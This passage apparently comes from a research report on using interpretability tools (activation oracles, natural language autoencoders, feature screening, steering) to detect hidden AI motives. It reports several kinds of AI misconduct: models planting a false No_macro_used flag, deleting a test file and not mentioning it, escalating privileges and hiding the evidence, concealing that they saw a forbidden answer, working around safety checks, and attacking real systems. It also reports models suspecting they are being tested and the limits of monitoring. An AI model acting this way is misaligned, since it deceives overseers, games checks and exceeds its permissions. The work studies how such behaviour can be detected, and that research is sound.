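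*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models and found their answers often too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently false when the researchers pressed for specifics. Many apparent successes came from what the paper calls text inversion. An oracle that has learned to reproduce nearby words can recover "some owners mention vibration" from the activation and paraphrase it as "the assistant is raising a concern about the product", which the overseer could have learned from the transcript. An oracle can also answer from general knowledge, such as that shopping assistants often earn commissions. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post about the same work, the researchers report some signal on tasks close to the oracles' training, but say they found it very difficult to judge how well the oracles worked.

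Two checks would help separate these possibilities. If the oracle gives the same answer without the activation, the answer came from the question or from general knowledge. If an ordinary model gives the same answer after reading the nearby text, the oracle may only have reconstructed that text from the activation.

An oracle can also fail to read a secret if it is trained on a model that already keeps that secret. The original oracles were trained on a clean version of the target model, before the secret was added. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained oracles on the activations of models that already kept a Taboo word secret. These oracles became specifically bad at reading that word, even though it was still present in the activations and the clean oracle could recover it. MINT describes a follow-up by Fornasiere and colleagues whose title states its finding, *Activation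 Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model*. An auditor of a commercial adviser may have no clean version, particularly if the adviser picked up its habit early in training.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't require the overseer to ask a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026. They wanted a tool that would turn up possibilities nobody had thought to ask about. An NLA has two parts, each built from a copy of the target model.

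The *verbalizer*, which turns an activation into text, always gets the same prompt. The prompt asks for a description made up of four or five snippets and contains a special token, which the researchers replace with the scaled activation. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$.

The *reconstructor*, which turns the text back into an activation, consists only of the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, without access to the original conversation, and produces a list of numbers, $AR(z)$, which should match the original activation $h$.

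The researchers train both parts to reduce the average squared distance between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2.$$

They report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}.$$

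If guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's reconstruction gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would have an FVE of 1.

Training has two stages. A model writes nonsense when it is first given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers begin with a warm start. They cut passages of text off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be attending to at the cut. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4.

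The second stage no longer uses the summaries. The verbalizer describes new activations, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor keeps learning from these descriptions. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

### Why an accurate reconstruction can come from a false description

The loss doesn't measure whether a description is true, or even meaningful. If the verbalizer wrote "teapot" whenever the adviser represented its commission, and the reconstructor learned to turn "teapot" into the right numbers, the loss would be just as low as if the verbalizer had written "commission". Something close to this happened in early experiments without a warm start, where some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE went up. The warm start and a penalty for straying too far from the verbalizer's initial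 style keep the descriptions readable, but they don't ensure that the descriptions are true.

False statements can also survive because they barely harm the reconstruction, or even improve it. If an activation represents Korean history in general, naming a particular Korean chronicle may help the reconstructor produce roughly the right activation, whether or not the conversation mentioned that chronicle. Similarly, "a salesman talking down a rival to earn his commission" might work well for reconstructing an activation that represents only an appliance, a drawback and a comparison. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could add the motive itself.

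The warm start adds a bias of its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to work out what a model "must be 'thinking about'" from the text alone, so the verbalizer begins by imitating another model's guesses. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They used mostly ordinary documents for this stage, with few conversations, partly to avoid teaching the verbalizer assumptions about how an AI assistant thinks.

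An FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of a description is true, or that it covers 70% of what matters. Topic and grammar may account for much of the variation between activations. A representation of the adviser's commission could matter greatly to the charge but account for very little of that variation, so leaving it out of the description would barely lower the FVE.

### Testing the descriptions

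The researchers first tested whether the verbalizer and reconstructor were passing information through a hidden code, such as particular words or their order. If they were, changing the words or their order would ruin the reconstruction even if the meaning stayed the same. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow as training continued. Condensing a description to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered it more, but those changes also remove information. The researchers found little sign of a code, though they expect that one would eventually develop if they trained the NLA hard enough.

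The descriptions were then checked for accuracy. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was run on ordinary text, a smaller model extracted checkable claims from its descriptions, and each claim was compared with the text. The NLA made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training even as reconstruction improved.

The NLA was more likely to invent specific details, such as a named source or a quotation, than to get the theme wrong. For a passage about the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, it would correctly give the theme as "Joseon dynasty historical records" but might invent a source or quotation. Most false claims were still related to the passage. The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that a claim about the final token was more likely to be true if it had already appeared in descriptions of the earlier ones.

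The reconstructor provides another possible check, because deleting a claim that reflects the activation should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting relevant false claims worsened it more than deleting irrelevant ones. For individual passages, the results were too noisy to determine whether a given claim was true.

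All these accuracy tests check claims about the text, such as whether a passage names a certain king. Claims about what the model was thinking, such as whether the adviser was considering its commission, can't be checked against the passage, so their error rate is unknown. Themes may be more reliable than details there too, but the verbalizer could also describe subject matter well and motives poorly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did check claims against what the activation contains, and found that SAE features generally supported the NLA's claims. However, the claims were often more specific than the features, so the features may not confirm the detail on which an accusation of manipulation depends.

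### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

The best evidence that NLAs can reveal what a model represents but does not write comes from a study of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Because the researchers could not directly check what Claude Opus 4.6 believed, they changed how likely it was to suspect a test and looked at whether the NLA's descriptions changed accordingly.

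For each transcript, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses, had the verbalizer describe each activation, and used an AI grader to look for references to a test. They counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to one. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the AI grader agreed with them 97% of the time.

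The first comparison was between tests and real use. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA indicated that the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never said it suspected this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. In ordinary conversations on claude.ai, the rate was below 1%.

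In the second manipulation, the researchers steered the model with a direction they computed by subtracting its activations on a neutral prompt from its activations on a prompt saying it was being tested. Adding this direction to the model's activations made the NLA report awareness of being tested more often on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it made these reports less frequent.

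Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For instance, a bare chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. For every evaluation, the NLA reported awareness as often as it did with the original prompts or less often, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

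Real conversations and rewritten prompts look less like tests, so a verbalizer that inferred "this looks like a test" from the subject matter would give the same results. Steering is better evidence that the verbalizer responds to what is inside the model, because it changes the activations while the prompt stays the same. But steering also inserts the concept of testing, and a model can represent that concept without believing that it applies. For example, the grader marked two of 50 internal coding transcripts as aware of being tested, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. A customer who asks an adviser how sales tricks work might cause the same false alarm.

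The NLA also failed seriously in one of the study's simulated scenarios, which tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle. The model learns that Kyle plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The NLA indicated that the model suspected a test less often than the model said so openly. The responses ran to thousands of tokens and the suspicion took up a small part of them, so a sample of 50 random tokens often missed it. More surprisingly, even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. A judge who relied on the NLA alone would have missed some of the suspicion written in the transcript.

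The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers read. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, researchers who read 50 descriptions per transcript would wrongly mark about 5% of transcripts as aware, and about 39% if they read 500. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare one set of conversations with another. A rate of 20% does not mean the model believed it was being tested a fifth of the time.

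Different tools also sometimes agree only weakly, as the probe and the verbalizer did in Claude Mythos Preview. They may have been picking up different aspects of the same state, or one may have been wrong. An overseer with only the two readings can't tell which explanation is right.

An overseer could instead have asked the model whether the transcript came from a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the NLA. First, a follow-up question lets the model draw conclusions from the whole conversation that it had not reached when it first answered, whereas the verbalizer sees a single activation. Second, the model might lie. The verbalizer has an incentive to put everything it can into the description, so it may report honestly even when the target model would not. This argument is plausible, but the researchers did not test it on a model that was trying to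 hide something from the verbalizer.

### Examples that the target model can check

De Schamphelaere and colleagues approach verification differently. Their tool writes text that should produce a similar activation when the target model reads it, rather than text that describes the activation. Training rewards the tool for the cosine similarity between the two activations, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction. Anyone with access to the target model can check the match by running the text through it.

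On held-out activations from Qwen3.6-27B, the tool's best text out of 64 attempts had an average similarity of 0.87, after the researchers subtracted the part that all activations share. The best passages from a search of 10 million tokens reached 0.60. The tool also conveyed concepts about as well as an NLA. When an AI judge had to identify the concept behind a steering direction from ten options, it was right 95.8% of the time with eight of the tool's texts, 92.8% with an NLA's descriptions and 61.4% with corpus passages. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, but the tool's texts were only about a quarter as long as the NLA's descriptions.

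For the adviser's remark about vibration, the tool might write a scene in which a dealer tells a customer that a rival's van rattles. The overseer could confirm that this scene puts the target model in a similar state, but couldn't check an NLA's description this way. The overseer would still have to work out what the scene and the remark share, which could be the dealer's motive or the rattling.

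The tool is also poor at exact details. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained models to react to a trigger and gave the tool the direction that detected it. When the trigger was a theme such as Norway or dogs, 69% of the tool's texts named it, but none did when it was a three-digit code. The tool also did worse than an NLA on two of three tests of intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. *WorkspaceBench* is now a larger test of this ability, with 3,356 questions about the intermediate results that a model computes on the way to its output. Questions about an adviser's motives lack the known answers that these questions have.

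### Reading a description as a judge

Suppose the verbalizer produces this at the word "vibration": "Advice nudging a buyer towards a sponsored appliance; commission of €45; buyer lives on the third floor." The tests so far suggest some rules for reading it.

1. Check every claim about the conversation against the transcript. If the man never mentioned which floor he lives on, the verbalizer made that up. One invention doesn't discredit the rest, because inventions are common even in descriptions whose theme is right.
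2. Give more weight to the theme than to the details. The nudge deserves investigation, while the €45 is worth little unless it appears in the operator's records.
3. Choose which tokens to read before seeing any descriptions, and disclose all of them. Somebody who reads hundreds of descriptions and presents the worst one can make almost any adviser look guilty.
4. Look for the same claim at neighbouring tokens, but do not count each repetition as a new witness. The same verbalizer wrote them all, and its habits will repeat along with whatever it has read correctly.
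5. Ask an ordinary model to guess the adviser's thoughts from the transcript. If it also suggests a nudge towards a sponsored product, the description may contain nothing that came from inside the adviser.
6. Run the tool on innocent conversations that resemble this one, such as those of an adviser that earns the same commission on both machines. If the nudge appears there too, it is a poor sign of guilt.
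7. With an oracle, start with a neutral question, then ask leading questions in both directions. An answer that changes with the wording is not evidence.
8. Don't treat a clean description as proof of innocence. In the blackmail test, the NLA missed suspicions that the model had written down.

A description that passes all these checks could still be wrong. Before fully trusting what its NLAs suggest, Anthropic tries to corroborate it with independent methods.

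### What it costs

Training an NLA means training two language models together. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end H100 chips and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The largest models require far more compute.

Using the NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens of output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer conversations. This rules out reading every token during training and limits audits of long transcripts to selected passages.

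SAE features and probes need only a small calculation once the activations are available, and collecting activations is no longer a serious obstacle. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting them from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in a single overnight run. An overseer could therefore screen whole conversations with a probe or a set of features and run the NLA only on the passages that stand out. However, the NLA would then not describe any passage that the screening missed.

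## Testing whether the reasoning shown produced the behaviour

A concept can be active in a model without affecting what the model writes. Suppose a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the shopping adviser's state at the word "vibration" as a nudge towards a sponsored product, and the description passes every check. The adviser was then probably representing its commission at that moment. It may have mentioned vibration because of the commission. It may also have mentioned it because the man lives in a flat, with the commission active only because the operator's prompt had brought it up. Or it may have chosen the remark first and then represented that it suited the sponsor. The description could look the same in all three cases, so somebody has to change something and see whether the remark changes too.

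### Steering, removal and attribution graphs

When researchers steer a model, they change its activation $h$ by a multiple of the chosen direction $v$:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha v.$$

A negative $\alpha$ weakens the concept. To get a direction for the commission, they could average the adviser's activations on prompts that mention a commission and subtract the average on matched prompts that don't. If the adviser makes the vibration remark less often as $\alpha$ falls and more often as it rises, the representation of the commission probably contributes to the remark.

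A large enough push in any direction can remove a remark just by making the model write worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two precautions against this. The researchers limited the push to about a tenth of the typical size of an activation, roughly the largest push possible before the model's output began to degenerate. They also steered with control directions, built the same way from pairs of sentences unrelated to the behaviour, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. If suppressing the commission removed the vibration remark in 60 of 100 reruns and a control direction removed it in 55, the overseer would have learned almost nothing about the commission's effect on the remark.

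Removing a direction is a more exact intervention than subtracting a fixed amount of it. If $v$ has length 1, the researchers take out just as much of it as the activation contains:

$$h \rightarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

For example, removing $v = (1, 0)$ from $h = (3, 4)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. Subtracting $5v$ would give $(-2, 4)$, which the model may treat as the opposite of the concept instead of its absence. If the adviser still makes the remark after the removal, it did not need that direction to produce it, but the same information may exist in another direction or at another layer.

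An attribution graph estimates causes without changing the model's activations. Researchers choose an output and calculate how much its score $y$ would rise if each active sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature became slightly stronger. Multiplying that rate by the feature's actual strength $f_i$ gives its estimated contribution:

$$\text{contribution}_i \approx f_i \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i}.$$

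Suppose $y$ measures a model's preference for writing 491 over 492. A feature with strength 2 and a rate of 0.8 contributes about 1.6 in favour of 491, and one with strength 1.5 and a rate of −0.6 contributes about 0.9 in favour of 492, so the model leans towards 491. Repeating the calculation between features produces a network that runs from the prompt to the answer. The method assumes that the rate measured for a tiny change holds across a feature's whole strength, and it leaves out anything the autoencoder has no feature for.

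Researchers can also edit the conversation and run it again, which requires no access to activations. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian answer, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the user wrote "vodka". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian, so the word was not necessary for the switch. They suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English alongside answers left in the original language, and they later found data of that kind. An edit like this shows whether a fact in the conversation matters to the behaviour, but not which representation carries its effect.

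### Why Claude reported 491

Anthropic tried out attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, a user asked the model to use a code tool to work out a simple sum whose answer is 491. The auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer. It had been told that users could not see the tool's output, but also that it should report results accurately.

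The transcript looks bad for the model, and the NLA's descriptions seem to make it look worse, because some of them mention deception and knowing that something is incorrect. Someone who showed a judge only the description at the answer could have argued persuasively that the model lied deliberately.

However, those references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model was registering the mismatch rather than planning to deceive. The earlier descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and returned to that number when it answered.

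An attribution graph supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem, before it called the tool. When it wrote the answer, it drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more on its own.

This is a good defence against the charge that the model planned to deceive, but a less complete account of its conduct. The graph explains why the model wrote 491, but not why it did not mention the 492. The user was left with the right sum and a false impression of what the tool had returned. The defence also relies on the NLA having found no earlier sign of deception, and NLAs can miss things, as one did in the blackmail test.

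In the washing-machine case, a representation of the sale is stronger evidence of an aim if it appears before the adviser begins its sentence about vibration than if it appears only after the adviser has finished that sentence.

### The flag that denied using a macro

Claude Mythos Preview came closer to manipulating an overseer in the script where it used a forbidden macro. It set a variable called `No_macro_used` to true, but nothing in the program used that variable. The model apparently set it only to tell anyone checking the script that there was no macro.

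Besides calling the variable a trick, the NLA's descriptions at its tokens mentioned a "compliance marker" for potential checkers, and descriptions elsewhere included speculation about which parts of the file the grader would examine. If the descriptions are accurate, the model knew that the flag was false, represented how its overseer would check the work, meant to influence the result, and did not disclose how. Those are four of the five parts of a manipulation charge.

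Anthropic states that it did not test whether this reasoning about a grader affected what the model wrote. The model might have added the flag because similar flags had accompanied success earlier in training, and represented a grader only because such flags are meant for graders. To check, a researcher could suppress the representation of the grader as the model starts the script, or tell the model that nobody will grade this task, and then count how often the flag still appears.

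In a second case, Anthropic told the model to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a test that had been passing. The model deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It later reported that all five target tests passed but didn't mention the deletion. The instructions said that most of its reward would come from fixing the failing tests, but the model never wrote about being graded. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader at roughly 10% of the tokens, including a worry about being penalized for deleting tests.

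SAE features only partly supported these descriptions. One feature related to knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but none indicated awareness of a grader. Anthropic is inclined to trust the descriptions because they recurred often, and suspects that its autoencoder was too small to learn the relevant feature. That may be right, but all the descriptions came from one verbalizer, which can make the same error repeatedly. Here too, Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about grading led the model to delete the file.

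### Changing "reward" to "penalty"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a causal test of reasoning about a grader in a much simpler setting and on a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. The user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100, while a line of code in the system prompt gave a reward for even numbers. The model always chose an odd number when that line was absent, but almost always chose an even one when it was present, and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model recognised that even numbers earned the reward, suspected a test, and was considering both odd and even numbers.

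The researchers tested this by rewriting the NLA's description:

1. They took the description at the last character of the line of code, where the model represented the reward strongly.
2. They changed every mention of a reward to a penalty, so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized".
3. They used the NLA's reconstructor to turn the original and the edited text back into activations, and subtracted one from the other to get a direction $\Delta$.
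4. They averaged this direction over five descriptions of the same token and added it to the model's activation there, and nowhere else.

The addition was scaled to the size of the original activation:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

The model then chose odd numbers more often than after a push in a random direction. Every answer it gave was still a number, so the push had not simply disrupted its output.

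The number experiment is better evidence than the rhyme experiment, in which the researchers edited the description to replace a rabbit with a mouse. That edit added the word "mouse", so steering may only have made the model more likely to write that word. In the number experiment, the edit changed the reward but contained no instruction to write an odd number, so the answer could change only if the model combined the altered reward with the user's request.

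The result still has weaknesses. Small changes to the prompt affected how often Opus 4.6 chose even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through the public version of the model. A random direction is also a fairly weak control. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" may have added a general sense of disapproval to the activation, which could make a model more obedient whatever it believes about even numbers. A stronger control would make the same replacement in a description of something unrelated.

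The number experiment makes it more plausible that an NLA's description of unspoken reasoning about rewards can correspond to something that affects the answer, which is one link in the argument about the macro case. It doesn't show that this happened in Mythos Preview, where the grader was presumed rather than spelled out in the prompt. The experiment also involved no deception, since the model openly gave the user the wrong kind of number, whereas the flag in the macro case stated something false about the work.

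### Screening transcripts for features

Tests like these take too much effort to run on every transcript, so researchers first have to choose which transcripts to test. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used SAE features to do this. An automated system used matched pairs of examples to find features for a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend). The researchers added other features they had noticed while reading transcripts.

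Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest value in each one. It flagged a transcript if any of these values was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the system dropped clusters where a feature was active for a harmless reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character. The system then filtered the rest for worrying behaviour, and people read the worst clusters. Anthropic says it never used the features directly as a training signal.

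Ranking in the top 1% is only a reason to read a transcript. If the system tracked 20 independent features, about 18% of ordinary transcripts would exceed the threshold for at least one, since $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$. Longer transcripts would also tend to have higher maximum activations, because each feature has more chances to become active.

In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer's files for information about how its task would be scored, and it eventually found the grading criteria. In another, a feature for guilt and shame was active while the model emptied files instead of deleting them. The change Anthropic had asked for involved deleting the files, but Anthropic had accidentally left out the deletion tool. An overseer who saw only a feature's label might expect much worse behaviour.

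### Two cover-ups

In rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid that they had done so. Anthropic examined two of these cases, both from its own staff's coding sessions. It has not seen this behaviour in the final version.

In one session, the model had to edit files it had no permission to change. After a long search, it found a way to act with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and in its own text it described the approach as "sneaky". It also arranged for the evidence to be removed afterwards. In a code comment, it gave the innocent reason that this would keep later file comparisons tidy. As the model ran the clean-up, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the NLA's description of the step included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection".

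The comment is plausible enough that someone reading the code might have accepted it. The internal evidence gives an overseer reason to doubt it. However, Anthropic describes no experiment that suppressed the concealment features to see whether the model would then leave the evidence in place. The word "sneaky" and the features might both reflect the technique itself, which programmers would associate with malicious software whatever its user intended.

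In the other session, Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model accidentally wrote a search so broad that it returned the answer. It told nobody and submitted the number as its own estimate. It also gave a wider margin of error than it needed, reasoning in writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

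No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which supports the view that it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating and for holding privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. When the model chose the margin of error, features for strategic manipulation and for avoiding suspicion were active, and the NLA's description included a need to avoid seeming to have known the answer.

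In this case the written reasoning already reveals the concealment. The features also distinguish the innocent search from the guilty report that followed it. When the model wrote that it had not meant to see the answer, features for rationalising theft and for "just following orders" were active. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model regarded its excuse as somewhat disingenuous. That interpretation is open to question, because the excuse was true of the search, and such features could be active whenever a model writes an excuse.

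### When more of a feature means less of the act

Anthropic often found that strengthening a feature for some misdeed produced less of it. In another session with an early version of Mythos Preview, the model lacked the credentials to finish its task. When the user insisted that it had managed before, it began searching for credentials that nobody had given it. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points during the search.

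Weakening this feature made the hunt less common because the model no longer considered it and instead worked on the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also made the hunt less common, but because the model stopped, described the task as unsafe and often refused to continue. In some other settings, a moderate increase produced more of the bad behaviour and a large one produced less.

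Anthropic's explanation is that the feature carries both the idea of the act and a negative judgement of it. A small increase brings the idea to mind, while a large one triggers a response like guilt, which overrides the idea. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all unpleasant and agitated, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. This fits the explanation, although the similarity was only 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

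A steering test at a single strength can therefore mislead a judge. Suppose the defence strengthens a "pressuring the customer" feature in the shopping adviser, and the adviser stops mentioning tonight's deadline. The defence might argue that the feature cannot be causing the reminders, but the adviser may have stopped because the stronger feature made it treat its own behaviour as wrong. An investigator should try both strengthening and weakening the feature by several amounts, and read what the adviser writes each time, since a refusal and a plain recommendation would both count as "no reminder".

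The real cause may also be something nobody thought to include in the accusation. Anthropic took sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. It cut each session off just before the destructive act, then had the model continue from there while steering it with various directions. Directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made destructive acts more common. Directions for frustration or paranoia made them less common, as did directions for careful traits, such as being analytical or cautious.

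The calm directions seemed to work by making the model less likely to stop and think before acting. Without steering, the model's activations also showed more pleasant emotion and less unpleasant emotion just before a destructive act than before a harmless pause for thought. Because the steering results and the unsteered activations support the same explanation, this is one of the better-supported findings in the document. An overseer looking only for features about rule-breaking would have missed it.

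### Secrecy without a sense of wrongdoing

A feature for secrecy does not always mean the model believes it is doing something wrong. In another early session, an automated safety check stopped Mythos Preview from writing a risky permissions setting into a script. The model wrote that the check was right, then planned to leave the setting out and add a note telling the user to supply it when starting the program.

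While the model wrote this note, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, although the note mentioned none of them. But in the NLA's descriptions from the moment of the block, the model regarded its plan as legitimate, with phrases such as "deferring the flag to the user is the right call". The safety check caught the second attempt too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

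Anthropic reconciles the two readings by saying that the features track whether the model is getting around a check, not whether it thinks doing so is wrong. Someone who takes a spare key from under a neighbour's doormat to water the plants might think of it as sneaking in without feeling guilty. The descriptions could also be wrong, or the model could have been talking itself into the plan. In any of these cases, active secrecy features could not prove that the shopping adviser knew it was doing wrong. They would support the claim that it represented hiding something, but would not show what it was hiding or why.

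### Does a model behave well because it suspects a test?

An auditor might test a shopping adviser by building a fake shop with secret sponsorships and seeing whether the adviser reveals them. In a similar test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview played a consumer assistant whose operator told it to work sponsored products into its answers to cooking questions without disclosing the sponsorship. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model thought its integrity was being tested, though it never said so. If this suspicion affects the model's behaviour, the auditor learns less about how it treats real customers.

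Anthropic examined this by suppressing three directions in an early version of the model: one for recognising a test, one for noticing that somebody is monitoring the output, and one for behaving differently when observed. This moderately increased misbehaviour across a large set of simulated conversations. The biggest increase was in helping people with harmful requests. Deception towards users rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Suppressing the control directions had smaller effects, or none that the researchers could distinguish from chance.

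The model's suspicion of being tested therefore seems to improve its behaviour somewhat, so a clean result from a fake shop should count as weaker evidence than the same result from a real one. But even with these directions suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

### Later models

Anthropic used the same kind of monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7 and reported related findings for later models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, concludes from internal evidence that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive while taking them. The spare-key problem in Mythos Preview is a reason for caution about this conclusion, since a model can represent an act as both rule-breaking and justified.

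In the June document, Anthropic also reports a test that was missing from the macro case. It steered Mythos 5 against awareness of a grader and found that this changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. Reasoning about graders had increased during training and was less common when people used the model for real work. The steering result is direct evidence that representing a grader can affect what a model tells people about its work, which makes it a little harder to read the `No_macro_used` flag as innocent. But the change could be anything from a different tone to fewer false claims, and Mythos 5 is not the model that wrote the flag.

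Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model occasionally worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This and similar behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, always to finish the user's task. Overstating the user's permission also misleads an overseer, in this case an automated one. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception.

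### What the models believed during the 2026 break-ins

The most thorough attempt to test a model's stated reasons concerns incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In July 2026, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had said they believed.

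In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. To test whether this belief explained its actions, researchers returned to the point where it was about to commit to the upload, changed the evidence it saw and let it continue.

When researchers gave the model clearer signs that its target was a real system, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it went ahead with actions outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made attacks less common.

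The belief still mattered, though. When the researchers added a line saying outright that the connection led to a live machine on the public internet, the model never continued with the original upload, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The weaker signs may have led it to mention a possibility that it still considered unlikely. The experiments suggest that its stated belief was a poor explanation for its persistence, but they don't prove that the belief was insincere.

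Internal evidence added little to this. In 44 of 234 actions (19%) during which the model had explicitly called its environment simulated, NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real, though nothing in the nearby text suggested it. The researchers also examined 2,430 answers in which the model, when questioned, had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of these (4%), the descriptions consistently portrayed the model as rationalising.

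Anthropic regards these results as only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. It points out that the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so an apparent sign of rationalisation, such as the description "building a justification for continuing", may just summarise the text. The shopping case would have the same problem, because "making the case for machine A" would accurately describe any honest recommendation of A.

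Comparing suspect answers with innocent ones can help. An unreleased research model had also attacked outside systems. When asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, it often said no and then carried on. The researchers found consistent signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers, and no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. That makes it less likely that the NLA produces signs of rationalisation indiscriminately. But the text of the answers also differed, since the model had to argue for continuing only when it carried on.

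Researchers can also compare two possible causes by changing one at a time. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. In reruns of the original transcript, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years left this at about 67%. Adding a notice that access was not permitted lowered it to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. A firm prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero. The model's behaviour therefore depended on whether it had permission rather than on whether the company was real.

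Anthropic warns that its edits could not perfectly recreate the original conditions, and that a model may keep misbehaving in a rerun partly because the earlier transcript already contains misbehaviour. It trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than reruns or internal evidence, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting reasoning and answers. This ranking is surprising because the written reasoning had already misled the company once in this case.

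The method would suit the shopping adviser case well. An investigator could rerun the conversation once without the commission and once with the concrete floor. If the vibration remark disappears only when the commission is removed, the investigator has reason to look for the representation that connects the commission to the remark and suppress it in the original conversation.

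## Putting the evidence before the judge

By this point in the shopping adviser's case, an investigator may have a transcript, probe scores, descriptions of activations and the results of reruns. The judge has probably never trained a probe, and can't tell whether the investigator chose a sensible layer or left out reruns that contradicted the findings. Someone has to select and explain the evidence, and there may be so much of it that another AI does this. Most proposals try to keep such a presenter honest by giving it an opponent or letting people question the accused model directly.

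### Debate with transparency tools

In AI debate, which is a training method, two AIs argue for different answers to a question and a human judge decides which of them wins. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a version in which each debater can also look inside the other:

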